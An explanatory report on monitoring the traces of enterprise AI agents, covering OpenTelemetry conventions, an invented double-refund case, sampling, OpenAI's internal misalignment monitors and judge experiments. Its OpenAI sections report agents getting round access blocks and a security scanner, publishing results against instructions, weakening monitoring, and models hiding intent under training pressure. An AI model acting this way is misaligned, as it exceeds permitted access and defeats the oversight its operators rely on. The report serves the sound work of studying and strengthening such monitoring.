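# Monitoring the records of enterprise AI agents: behaviour, user experience, security and model improvement

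## What an agent's records contain and what companies ask of them

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. For example, an agent handling a refund request can look up the order and send the money, while a plain chatbot can only explain how refunds work. The model only produces text, so it relies on a layer of ordinary software called the harness. The harness supplies the instructions and the user's message, lists the available tools, runs the tool calls the model writes, and puts each result into the model's next input. A single customer request may take five or ten rounds of tool calls, and in larger systems one agent hands parts of the job to other agents.

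The software that coordinates all this records every model call, tool call and hand-off. These records are the agent's orchestration data. Engineers keep them, as they keep any log, to find out where something broke or slowed down. A company can also use them to judge whether its agents behave well and serve their users, to catch abnormal behaviour that matters for security, and to improve the models.

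Tests before release are not enough on their own. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. The model is also only one part of a system that includes servers, tools and users. For example, a test of a refund agent will probably use a dummy payment service that responds immediately, so an agent that mishandles slow responses will pass.

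The NIST report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It catalogues what practitioners find hard, but does not measure how many faults testing misses. Its authors call best practices and validated methods for monitoring "nascent". Three of their six categories of monitoring directly concern agent records: whether the system still works as intended, how it serves its users, and whether it is secure against attack and misuse. They also want the findings to inform system design and the tests themselves.

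### Spans, traces and the identifiers that join them

The basic unit of orchestration data is the span, which records one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labelled values called attributes. It also contains the identifier of its parent, the step that triggered it. These identifiers link the spans of one request into a tree, called a trace.

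Programs from different makers can share tools for reading traces only if they label the data in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for software telemetry in general. In April 2024 it formed a group to do the same for generative AI, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a walkthrough by the database company Greptime.

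OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes the `invoke_agent` span, which covers one complete run of an agent. Its attributes include the agent's name and version and, if the run failed, an error type such as `timeout`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes the spans for model and tool calls. A `chat` span covers one call to a model and records the model that the harness requested, the model that answered, the reason the output stopped, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An `execute_tool` span covers one run of a tool, and a `retrieval` span covers one search in a document store.

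All spans in a trace share a trace id. Each tool call can also have its own id, which appears in the model output that requested the call, so a reader who has the messages can match an action to the text that prompted it. The session is one level above the trace and includes all the exchanges between a user and an agent that belong to one conversation or task. The attribute `gen_ai.conversation.id` identifies the session. Without it, a customer's first message and a follow-up ten minutes later can end up as two unrelated traces. OpenTelemetry asks for this id only where the software has it readily available, and leaves applications that manage their own conversation history to add it themselves. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, requires it on every span that its product will group into a conversation.

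A trace also breaks when a request passes from one program to another and the second program starts its own trace. A web standard called W3C Trace Context prevents this by having the caller send its trace id and current span id with the request, so that the receiver can open its own span under the caller's. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Greptime explains that the tool server's span nests under the agent's span if both sides pass the context on. Otherwise, the agent and the server write two unconnected traces.

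Hand-offs between agents have the same weakness. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of six agents at IBM that exchange tasks over the Agent2Agent protocol. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls in separate logs, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of every agent it reached. The IBM team notes that passing the trace context between agents would make it possible to follow a request directly. The problem seems common, as NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of its monitoring study, lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the barriers to monitoring.

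The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* still had the status "Development" in April 2026, and the project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry's *Moved*). Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found on August 21 that the new repository still had Development status and no official release. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model's provider and changed how spans hold the chat history, but OpenTelemetry tells older recording libraries to keep emitting the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones. A company with two libraries may therefore have records under both sets of names, and a search written for one will miss the other without warning. Wang advises companies to settle on one version to emit and test against it, which seems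 right.

### A refund paid twice

In this invented example, a customer tells an online shop that a $150 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's agent looks up the order, retrieves the refund policy and calls the refund tool, but the call times out. The agent calls the tool again, receives a confirmation, and tells the customer that $150 is on its way. Both calls result in a payment, so the customer is refunded twice, and leaves a five-star rating.

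| Step | Span | Duration | What else the span records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 40.0 s | Agent version, conversation id; parent of all the spans below |
| 2 | `chat` | 1.4 s | 1,150 tokens in, 35 out; output ends in a tool call |
| 3 | `execute_tool lookup_order` | 0.3 s | No error |
| 4 | `chat` | 1.2 s | 1,420 tokens in, 30 out; output ends in a tool call |
| 5 | `retrieval refund-policy` | 0.2 s | No error |
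| 6 | `chat` | 1.9 s | 2,310 tokens in, 60 out; output ends in a tool call |
| 7 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 30.0 s | Error type `timeout` |
| 8 | `chat` | 1.5 s | 2,420 tokens in, 70 out; output ends in a tool call |
| 9 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 1.1 s | No error |
| 10 | `chat` | 2.4 s | 2,530 tokens in, 95 out; normal stop |

The harness resends the whole conversation with every model call, so the input keeps growing even though the model writes only 290 tokens in total. The largest increase comes from the refund policy text.

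The damage happens between steps 7 and 9. The harness waits 30 seconds for a tool, but the payment service took 31. It paid the customer and sent its confirmation after the harness had stopped waiting. The model's next input contained only the timeout, which didn't show whether the payment had gone through, but the model treated it as a failure. The shop's refund tool doesn't send an idempotency key, which is payment engineers' standard guard against this problem. The key is a unique code that stays the same when a caller repeats a request, so the service can discard the repeat.

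The shop paid out $300 for a $150 lamp, and the agent's closing message was false. The customer, who had an answer in 40 seconds, would still say the agent behaved well and served them. A human reviewer will notice both problems quickly. A company with many thousands of sessions will more likely use a model judge, a language model that reads a trace and scores or classifies it. The company will have to tell the judge whose interests count. The five-star rating reflects only the customer's view, and the customer benefited from the overpayment.

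It is harder to tell whether this is a fault or fraud. The timeout suggests a fault, but the customer could have learnt that refunds time out at busy hours and returned to exploit this. The order notes could also have contained a line telling the agent to pay every refund twice. That would be a prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. All three explanations could produce the same tool calls, so an investigator needs other sessions to tell them apart, and above all a baseline, a statistical description of what this agent normally does. Behaviour that departs from the baseline is an anomaly, whether or not it is harmful.

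Suppose the shop builds a detector for such cases, and 20 of its 10,000 sessions this month are truly bad. The detector flags 18 of the 20, a sensitivity of 90%. It also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 1%. Reviewers therefore receive about 118 sessions, of which 18 are bad, a precision of about 15%. Precision is this low despite the small false-positive rate because bad sessions are rare. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring among the field's open questions, and the low precision of detectors for rare cases is a large part of the reason it remains open.

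The shop may also ask whether a model should learn from the session. The session's trajectory, the ordered sequence of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions, could be used for training. Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number called the reward. If the shop uses the star rating as the reward, this trajectory counts as a success, and training makes a second payment after a timeout more likely. If the shop marks the whole session as a failure, training also discourages the order lookup and the policy search, which were fine. The model may not be what needs fixing, since an idempotency key in the refund tool would have prevented the loss without any training.

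### What the trace leaves out

By default the shop would have little more than the table. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, recording software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless its user opts in, because such content is often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are opt-in too. The default trace therefore contains two runs of `issue_refund`, one with a timeout and one without, but no amount, order number or payee. Two legitimate refunds for two broken lamps would leave the same trace. Turning on content capture adds those details to both calls, because arguments can be recorded even when a tool fails. The result field applies only when a tool succeeds, so the first refund call still has an error type in place of a result.

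Other systems record the business outcome. The second $150 appears in the payment ledger and the five stars in a survey tool, and someone has to join both to the trace. If the payment service passes on the trace context, a 31-second server span with no error appears under step 7, and a reader can see that the first payment succeeded after the agent had stopped waiting. The conventions also define an event for attaching a score to an operation, though Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry only carries the score. A person, a rule or a model judge has to produce it.

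What the records contain also depends on where in the system the company makes them. Many companies route their model calls through a gateway, a shared checkpoint between their applications and the model providers. Wang, whose employer sells a gateway, concedes that it misses planning, retrieval and tool work that never passes through it. If the shop's refund tool runs inside the harness, the gateway would record all five model calls but neither payment. An agent's name on a span also doesn't establish whose credentials the agent used.

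The model's reasoning is often the largest omission. Spans do not expose private reasoning, and providers commonly withhold some or all of it. Version 1.41 of the conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, so the shop might learn that 40 of the 70 output tokens in step 8, just before the second refund, were used for reasoning, but have none of the reasoning text.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), who work at Oracle, argue in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* that even a full transcript does not reliably show why an agent took a step. They describe an agent that diagnoses database failures and makes identical tool calls in two runs for different reasons. In one run it checks a network component because its plan goes through every layer in order, and in the other it checks the same component because of a code in the error message. The model's text may not mention the reason, or may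 give a justification made up afterwards, and the wording varies so much between runs that a company can hardly compare a thousand cases. They propose making the agent fill in fixed fields at each step for what it intends, what it concludes from the result, and how that changes its plan.

Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that these fields are self-reports, which an agent can fill with a plausible but inaccurate account. They therefore have separate programs log the actual requests to tool servers, the shell commands and the file changes in a place where the agent cannot alter them, and a script compares those logs with the agent's account. In their own deployment, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but the request it sent named Ashburn. The comparison can catch errors about actions, but it does not make motives any more certain. In the refund example, it would establish whether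 both calls concerned the same order, but not why the agent made the second. The evidence so far is thin because it comes from a preliminary deployment on one diagnostic agent, and tests on other kinds of work are still under way.

### Where to keep the messages

OpenTelemetry describes three arrangements for content. A company can record none, which is the default, or choose between two places to store it. Recording none is cheap and leaves no customer text to leak, but the remaining records are of very little use for judging quality, investigating fraud or training models.

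The second arrangement puts instructions, messages and outputs on the span. A reviewer who opens step 8 can read what the model received and wrote without looking it up elsewhere. However, a long conversation can exceed what a monitoring system accepts in one attribute, and everyone with permission to view traces can read the customer's words. OpenTelemetry considers this arrangement suitable where the volume is manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the storage complies with them. It gives systems not yet in production as an example.

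For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the full text in a separate store, with only a reference to it on the span. The store can have its own access rules and deletion dates. An engineer can then see that a refund call timed out without reading the customer's address, while a fraud investigator with the right permission can follow the reference to the full text. Greptime claims that most teams in production eventually adopt this design but gives no figures. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 text still listed a common format for the references as future work, so a company that changes its monitoring product may have to rebuild the links. Still, this looks like the sensible choice for a company with customers, within the limits that privacy law and its contracts set on keeping such text.

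### What sampling throws away

Companies with many traces are tempted to keep only some of them. Suppose the shop keeps a random 1% of its sessions. Out of a million sessions it would keep 10,000, which is plenty to estimate the typical cost or the share of refund calls that time out. But the record of a particular rare event, such as the double refund, would have only a 1% chance of being kept.

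An attacker who spreads the work over several sessions gains from this. If an attack takes five sessions, each has a 99% chance of disappearing, and the probability that at least one remains is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049,$$

or about 4.9%. Even that flatters the method, because a single surviving session may look like an ordinary customer with an ordinary complaint. To notice a pattern the investigator needs at least two of the five, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. For a 95% chance of keeping at least one, the shop would have to retain about 45% of all sessions.

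The alternatives to random sampling also miss some cases. Some samplers decide when a span opens, before the outcome of the step is known. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry lists only one attribute that recording software should supply to the sampler at that point, the name of the operation, so these samplers cannot favour refunds that time out. Others wait until the trace is complete and then keep every trace with an error, which requires holding all traces in memory for a while. This would keep the trace of the double refund but miss an attack in which every tool call succeeds, the kind a competent attacker will prefer.

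The separate store avoids part of this problem. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for an upload hook, which is the company's own code that receives the instructions, inputs and outputs of each model call and can send them to storage. Recording software that supports the hook should run it whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The hook also receives the span, so the company can file the text under its trace id. It can also remove card numbers before the text is stored. A shop could then discard 99% of its spans and still have the messages from all five sessions of the attack.

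## OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how one of its models reviews the sessions of the coding agents that its own staff use. These agents can do more damage than a refund agent because they can reach some company systems, read the code and documentation of the safeguards around them, and in some cases try to change those safeguards. Unlike most companies, OpenAI has the full text of its agents' reasoning, so its results indicate how much a monitor can find when the records are nearly complete.

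### The March 2026 system

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons in text before it answers. Tarre reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) that it received the whole history of a session: the user's messages, the developer's standing instructions, the agent's replies and reasoning, and the tool calls with their outputs. It checked for behaviour that conflicted with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules.

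The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended, assigned it a category and a severity level, and alerted staff if it looked suspicious. People read only the suspicious cases, and OpenAI presents this as a way to limit how much they read of everyone else's conversations. Moderate alerts went to OpenAI's safety oversight team and to the team that investigates security incidents. The highest severity level is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly and consistently pursues a goal of its own.

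Records like these could help the refund shop explain its double payment. If the agent's reasoning before the second payment mentioned only the timeout, the agent probably retried carelessly, whereas reasoning that mentioned the order notes would suggest prompt injection. But the monitor's verdict could arrive half an hour after both payments had gone out.

By March OpenAI had run the system for five months on tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels and found further incidents that might have gone unnoticed.

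A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. Even if all of them were false, the false-positive rate over at least 10 million sessions would be about 0.01%. The shop's detector, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would have produced 100,000 false alerts on 10 million sessions. But any monitor can lower its false-positive rate by flagging less, and these numbers don't show how much this one missed.

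The monitor mainly found overeagerness. Agents worked around restrictions to finish the user's task, particularly when the wording of a request encouraged this. After one agent was denied access and tried several ways around the block, OpenAI found that its own developer instructions had encouraged the behaviour. Rewording the instructions made such incidents less frequent but did not end them. OpenAI reported no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

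### What the absence of severe cases proves

Suppose that $N$ sessions deserved the highest severity level, and that the monitor recognises each of them with probability $s$, its sensitivity. The chance that it flags none is

$$(1-s)^N.$$

If the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging each severe session, two such sessions would leave only a 1% chance of zero alerts, so zero alerts would be strong evidence that severe cases are almost absent. If that chance is 1%, even 298 severe sessions would leave a 5% chance of zero alerts. These figures assume that misses are independent, which is probably too generous. A monitor that cannot recognise one kind of deception will miss every instance of it, so zero alerts would be compatible with any number of such cases.

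OpenAI acknowledged in March that it could not yet confidently measure missed cases in open-ended real traffic. It had two weak pieces of evidence about the monitor's sensitivity. The first was employee reports, but employees report only what they notice, so a session that deceives the user and evades the monitor is neither reported nor flagged. The second was a separate evaluation in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. The monitor achieved a perfect result, but OpenAI noted that this test is easier than real use in several respects.

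OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a later overview, describes a more demanding approach. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for conditions in which a model misbehaves. The auditors change the task or its environment, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would still detect the misbehaviour. Any estimate of sensitivity needs sessions known to contain misbehaviour, and this method produces them, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that the auditors manage to provoke.

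### Auditing the unflagged sessions

A company can also have people read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose they read 300 and find nothing wrong. If a share $p$ of all unflagged sessions were bad, the chance of such a clean sample would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0099 \approx \frac{3}{300}.$$

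The shortcut $3/n$ works for any large sample, because $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05.

A miss rate of at most 1% could mean up to 100,000 misses over 10 million sessions. If the monitor had correctly flagged 1,000 bad sessions in the same traffic, its sensitivity could be as low as about 1%, even though the audit found no misses. Larger samples lower this limit on the miss rate only in proportion to their size. The table assumes that a reader needs ten minutes per session.

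| Unflagged sessions read, no miss found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Misses still possible in 10 million sessions | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 5,000 hours |

Even these bounds hold only if the readers recognise every bad session they read. If they recognise only half, the true bound is twice as high. The audit also reduces privacy, because people read the conversations of users whom the monitor had cleared.

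OpenAI has since built a random check into the system. In the version it described on October 29, 2026, most traffic first goes through activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A model then reads the conversation, reasoning and tool use in a random 5% of the traffic that the probes let through, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* explains that OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

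At a 5% sampling rate, a single session that the probes missed would probably escape the second look too, but if a fault recurs in 60 sessions, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them gets a second look. The check is limited as an audit of the coding agents because the sample excludes internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which skips the probes and goes directly to the reviewing model. The second reader is also a model, so the check would miss any kind of misbehaviour that this model cannot recognise. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic as a separate activity.

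### Traffic that never reaches the monitor

In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring, mainly from bespoke or local setups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week red-teaming exercise by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's configuration, and examined the system as it stood on July 21, 2026.

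*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. The remaining 0.8% is about eight times the maximum OpenAI gave in March, though the two estimates are months apart and may not count traffic in the same way. For agents that staff ran on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, a programming interface, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic was eligible, with substantial uncertainty. The exercise also revealed a flaw that could have kept hundreds of agent actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

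A coverage figure means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. The agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July were running in internal security evaluations, where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, so monitoring every coding session would not have helped. By the end of October, OpenAI claimed to monitor all internal Codex traffic. It also claimed to monitor every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

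### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Reading a model's reasoning works because models often write down what they are about to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models commonly say in plain words that they intend to cheat at a task, and that a second model can read this and flag the cheating.

In the same research, when OpenAI penalised models in training for such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. This makes sense, because cheating was still rewarded and only mentioning it was penalised. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning. There is a similar danger wherever a company uses a monitor's verdict as a reward. In guidelines of September 2026, OpenAI recommended that the automated graders used in training should not see the reasoning, according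 to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The rule is easy to break. OpenAI has accidentally trained some models on their reasoning, and then had to investigate the consequences.

A model's monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI evaluates it during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets from OpenAI's tests and the code for its score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). The score, g-mean², multiplies the monitor's sensitivity by the share of harmless cases it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

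These tests matter when comparing alert counts between model versions, because a new model that writes down less of its intent will produce fewer alerts even if it behaves no better. Even when a model writes a lot, its text is only partial evidence of its motives, as Vispute and Kadam warned.

### A model that reviews its own kind

OpenAI used one of its newest models to monitor agents built on its own models. Critics objected that a model that had started scheming might not report another instance of itself, and that monitoring is needed because nobody fully trusts the models.

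An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor accepts the concern about collusion and thinks the company has to watch for it and measure it. The researcher still favours the strongest models as monitors for now, partly because the main fault OpenAI observes is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also has several different monitors, including older models, read each trajectory.

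This is a good reply about overeager agents, because a monitor's task is to find violations and doesn't include getting the code finished. As a reply about scheming, it is close to circular, because the belief that the agents do not scheme rests largely on the monitors' reports. Using several monitors helps to the extent that they miss different things. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad sessions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if they missed the same sessions. Models from one company probably share more blind spots than models from different companies, since they share training methods and data.

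### From single actions to whole trajectories

The March monitor read complete sessions, but only after they had ended. Controls that run during a session commonly check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why checking actions one at a time was no longer enough.

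OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they were blocked, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it published its results in a public code repository, although its instructions limited it to an internal channel. In another case, a security scanner blocked a step, and the model tried again through a sequence of steps that could each look acceptable. Its intent to get past the scanner was explicit in its reasoning and its comments to the user. A rule that checks the refund agent's actions one at a time has the same weakness, because it would approve a $150 refund on a valid order and then approve the same refund a second time.

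OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions through long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory while the session is running. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining ones low severity. This evidence is encouraging but modest. OpenAI gave no counts, and the model may not have repeated its earlier actions, because its outputs vary and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. OpenAI had also built the safeguards after seeing failures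 of this kind, so the replay did not test how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

The severity ratings also deserve some suspicion. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out before running. A company that writes its own severity scale should decide in advance whether to rate actions by the damage they did or the damage they could have done.

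OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, credits the company for the pause but warns that repeatedly patching the latest symptom without solving the underlying problem amounts to "sitting on a time bomb". The replay cannot show whether OpenAI solved the underlying problem, because a successful patch would also pass it.

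Who decides after a pause matters as much as the alarm. Under the July design, the user decides. The user knows best what the task required but also wants it finished. In August, OpenAI chose a stricter rule for training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. In September, the monitors flagged a real breach of an isolated training environment within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

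OpenAI has also built a central stop control for research workloads into the infrastructure that runs its models, so individual projects do not need their own. The control can halt further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Monitoring fails if the agent can switch the monitor off. In October 2026, two OpenAI agents weakened parts of the monitoring during ordinary coding tasks after interpreting routine instructions as permission to do so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

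### What a company can copy without the reasoning

Most of OpenAI's March design needs only messages, tool arguments and results, which an ordinary company can keep. A model judge reads each complete session, chooses from fixed categories and severity levels, and passes suspicious cases to named people. For the double refund, the judge would need to read about 2,600 tokens plus its own instructions, because the last model call contains everything that came before. The agent read 9,830 tokens over its five calls, so the judge would increase the number of tokens read by a little over a quarter, not far from OpenAI's 20%.

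If the judge can't see the agent's reasoning, its questions should be about actions and outcomes. For example, it can easily check whether the agent issued more than one refund for an order if the shop records tool arguments, but it can hardly tell from the trace whether the agent intended to overpay. The category might be "repeated payment", and the severity might depend on the amount and whether the shop can recover it.

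A review after the session is too late to stop a duplicate refund, so the shop also needs a small version of the July pause. Its harness could hold any second refund on the same order until the payment service confirms what happened to the first, or until an employee approves it. This rule needs no model and should be stored where the agent cannot edit it. The Indian Express lists two more practices from OpenAI's guidelines that most companies could adopt. They can keep transcripts in write-once storage, which prevents later changes, and have urgent alerts contact an on-call person and pause the run automatically.

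The shop can measure its coverage by counting the payments in its ledger that have no reviewed trace. To estimate the judge's sensitivity, it can alter copies of 50 old sessions so that each contains a known fault, then run the judge on them. If the judge catches all 50, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 6% on its miss rate for those kinds of fault. A second judge from another provider may catch some of the faults the first one misses. OpenAI's alert rate can't replace these tests, because the company cautions that its researchers' findings may not apply to other settings.

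The audit becomes practical if the shop samples where harm is likely. Suppose that 800 of its 10,000 monthly sessions contain a refund call that timed out. If the shop read 300 unflagged sessions drawn from the whole month and found nothing, there could still be up to about 100 misses. If it drew the 300 from those 800 instead and found nothing, there could be up to about eight misses in that group. Either audit would take 50 hours.

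## Experiments on finding mistakes in agent traces

OpenAI's monitor checked for misalignment, but most faults in a company's agents are more ordinary, such as a wrong amount or a skipped instruction. Before a company can use a model judge to find these faults, it has to define them. Good behaviour has at least five parts, and the refund agent gets only some of them right.

| Part of good behaviour | What code can check | What needs a judge | The double refund |
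|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The ledger shows a payment for the order | Whether the reply settles the customer's problem | Pass |
| Instructions followed | Required fields, length, language | Whether the reply keeps to the sense of the instructions | Pass |
| Company policy kept | Total refunds do not exceed the price paid | Whether an exception had good grounds | Fail |
| Tools used correctly | Error codes, timeouts, argument formats | Whether the agent understood each result | Fail |
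| Resources not wasted | Tokens, duration, identical repeated calls | Whether a repeated call had a purpose | Doubtful |

A judge that reads only the agent's final answer will see a polite message about a $150 refund and pass it. A rule that compares total refunds with the order price would catch the mistake, because the agent refunded $300 on a $150 order. The rule should take its total from the payment ledger. The first refund call timed out even though the payment went through, so adding up only the successful calls in the trace would give $150. Counting every attempt would flag harmless retries after payments that really had failed.

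Many of the mistakes that newer models make are of this kind. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, examined 648 cases in which a model failed the same task all three times. Choosing the wrong tool explained only 2.5% of them. Mostly, the tool accepted the call, but the agent had passed the wrong values or mishandled the results. In a calendar task from *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), GPT-5.5 produced valid-looking files that ignored attendees' conflicting appointments. A few lines of code that compare the appointments would catch this error, which a check of the file format would miss.

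Vispute and Kadam also use code to turn their comparison of an agent's account with independent logs into a score between 0 and 1 for each session. Alerts on error messages would miss most of the failures in the experiments of *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several agents. About 75% of them were silent, meaning that the run produced a wrong result without an explicit error. An agent can also stop normally without finishing the job. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, give the example of a coding agent whose build process ends although the program still has bugs.

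### Recognising kinds of failure

Judges have to handle what code cannot, and three experiments from 2025 measured how well they do. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the kinds of failure that occur when several agents share a task. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems, with traces averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and used what they found to build a taxonomy called MAST. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result.

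Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure slightly overstates how reliable the categories are, because the annotators had just negotiated the definitions. A further round on two unfamiliar systems gave 0.79, which is better evidence that other people could use the categories.

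The team then had OpenAI's o1 model label 1,642 traces from seven systems. On a small held-out set that people had also labelled, 94% of o1's decisions were correct when its prompt included worked examples. It found 77% of the failure modes that people had marked, and 83% of those it reported were correct. These figures imply that a failure mode was present in only about 16% of the decisions, so a judge that always answered "absent" would have been 84% accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare judges. Without the examples, o1 found only 62% of the failure modes, and its agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, fell from 0.77 to 0.58. A company should probably include a few of its own labelled traces in its judge's prompt.

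Repeated steps were the most common single failure, at 15.7% of the total. Missing verification and incorrect verification together accounted for another 17.3%, although several systems had an agent assigned to verify the work. One of these systems approved a chess program that compiled but was unusable. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal of the task, that system's success rate rose by 15.6% with the same model.

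Verification remains a weakness in 2026. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found incorrect verification in 66% of failed traces from Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 14% of successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, it found incorrect verification in 94% of failed traces and 50% of successful ones. The label is clearly related to failure, but a company that rejected every trace with this label would reject half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful work.

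Judges seem to have become somewhat better at naming kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.84 for detailed labels and 0.91 for broad ones. F1 combines the share of real failures found with the share of reports that are correct. The o1 judge scored 0.80 on MAST, though the categories and traces differ. Human annotators in the 2026 study also agreed more on broad labels, so a company that only needs to know which team should look at a fault can use those.

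A borrowed taxonomy may not fit. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different parties and keep their own private context. Three MAST modes have no counterpart in that setting, including repeated steps, which were very common in the original data. The refund shop has only one agent, so it has even less use for categories about misunderstandings between agents. It would do better to read some of its own failed sessions and write a short list of failure types from them.

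### Naming the step that went wrong

An engineer who knows that a refund session broke policy still needs to find the mistake that caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a model could name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on research and web tasks. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling them. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those through discussion, so some of the reference labels are judgement calls.

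The best method for identifying the agent that made the mistake was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best for identifying the step, at 14.2%. GPT-4o identified the agent most accurately when given the whole log at once, and the step most accurately when given the log one step at a time, stopping at the first mistake it found. Both percentages are averages over runs with and without the correct answer to the original task provided to the judge. A company usually doesn't have that answer. Without it, none of the three methods beat random guessing at identifying the step in the shorter logs, which have at most ten steps. The best method was right 16.6% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

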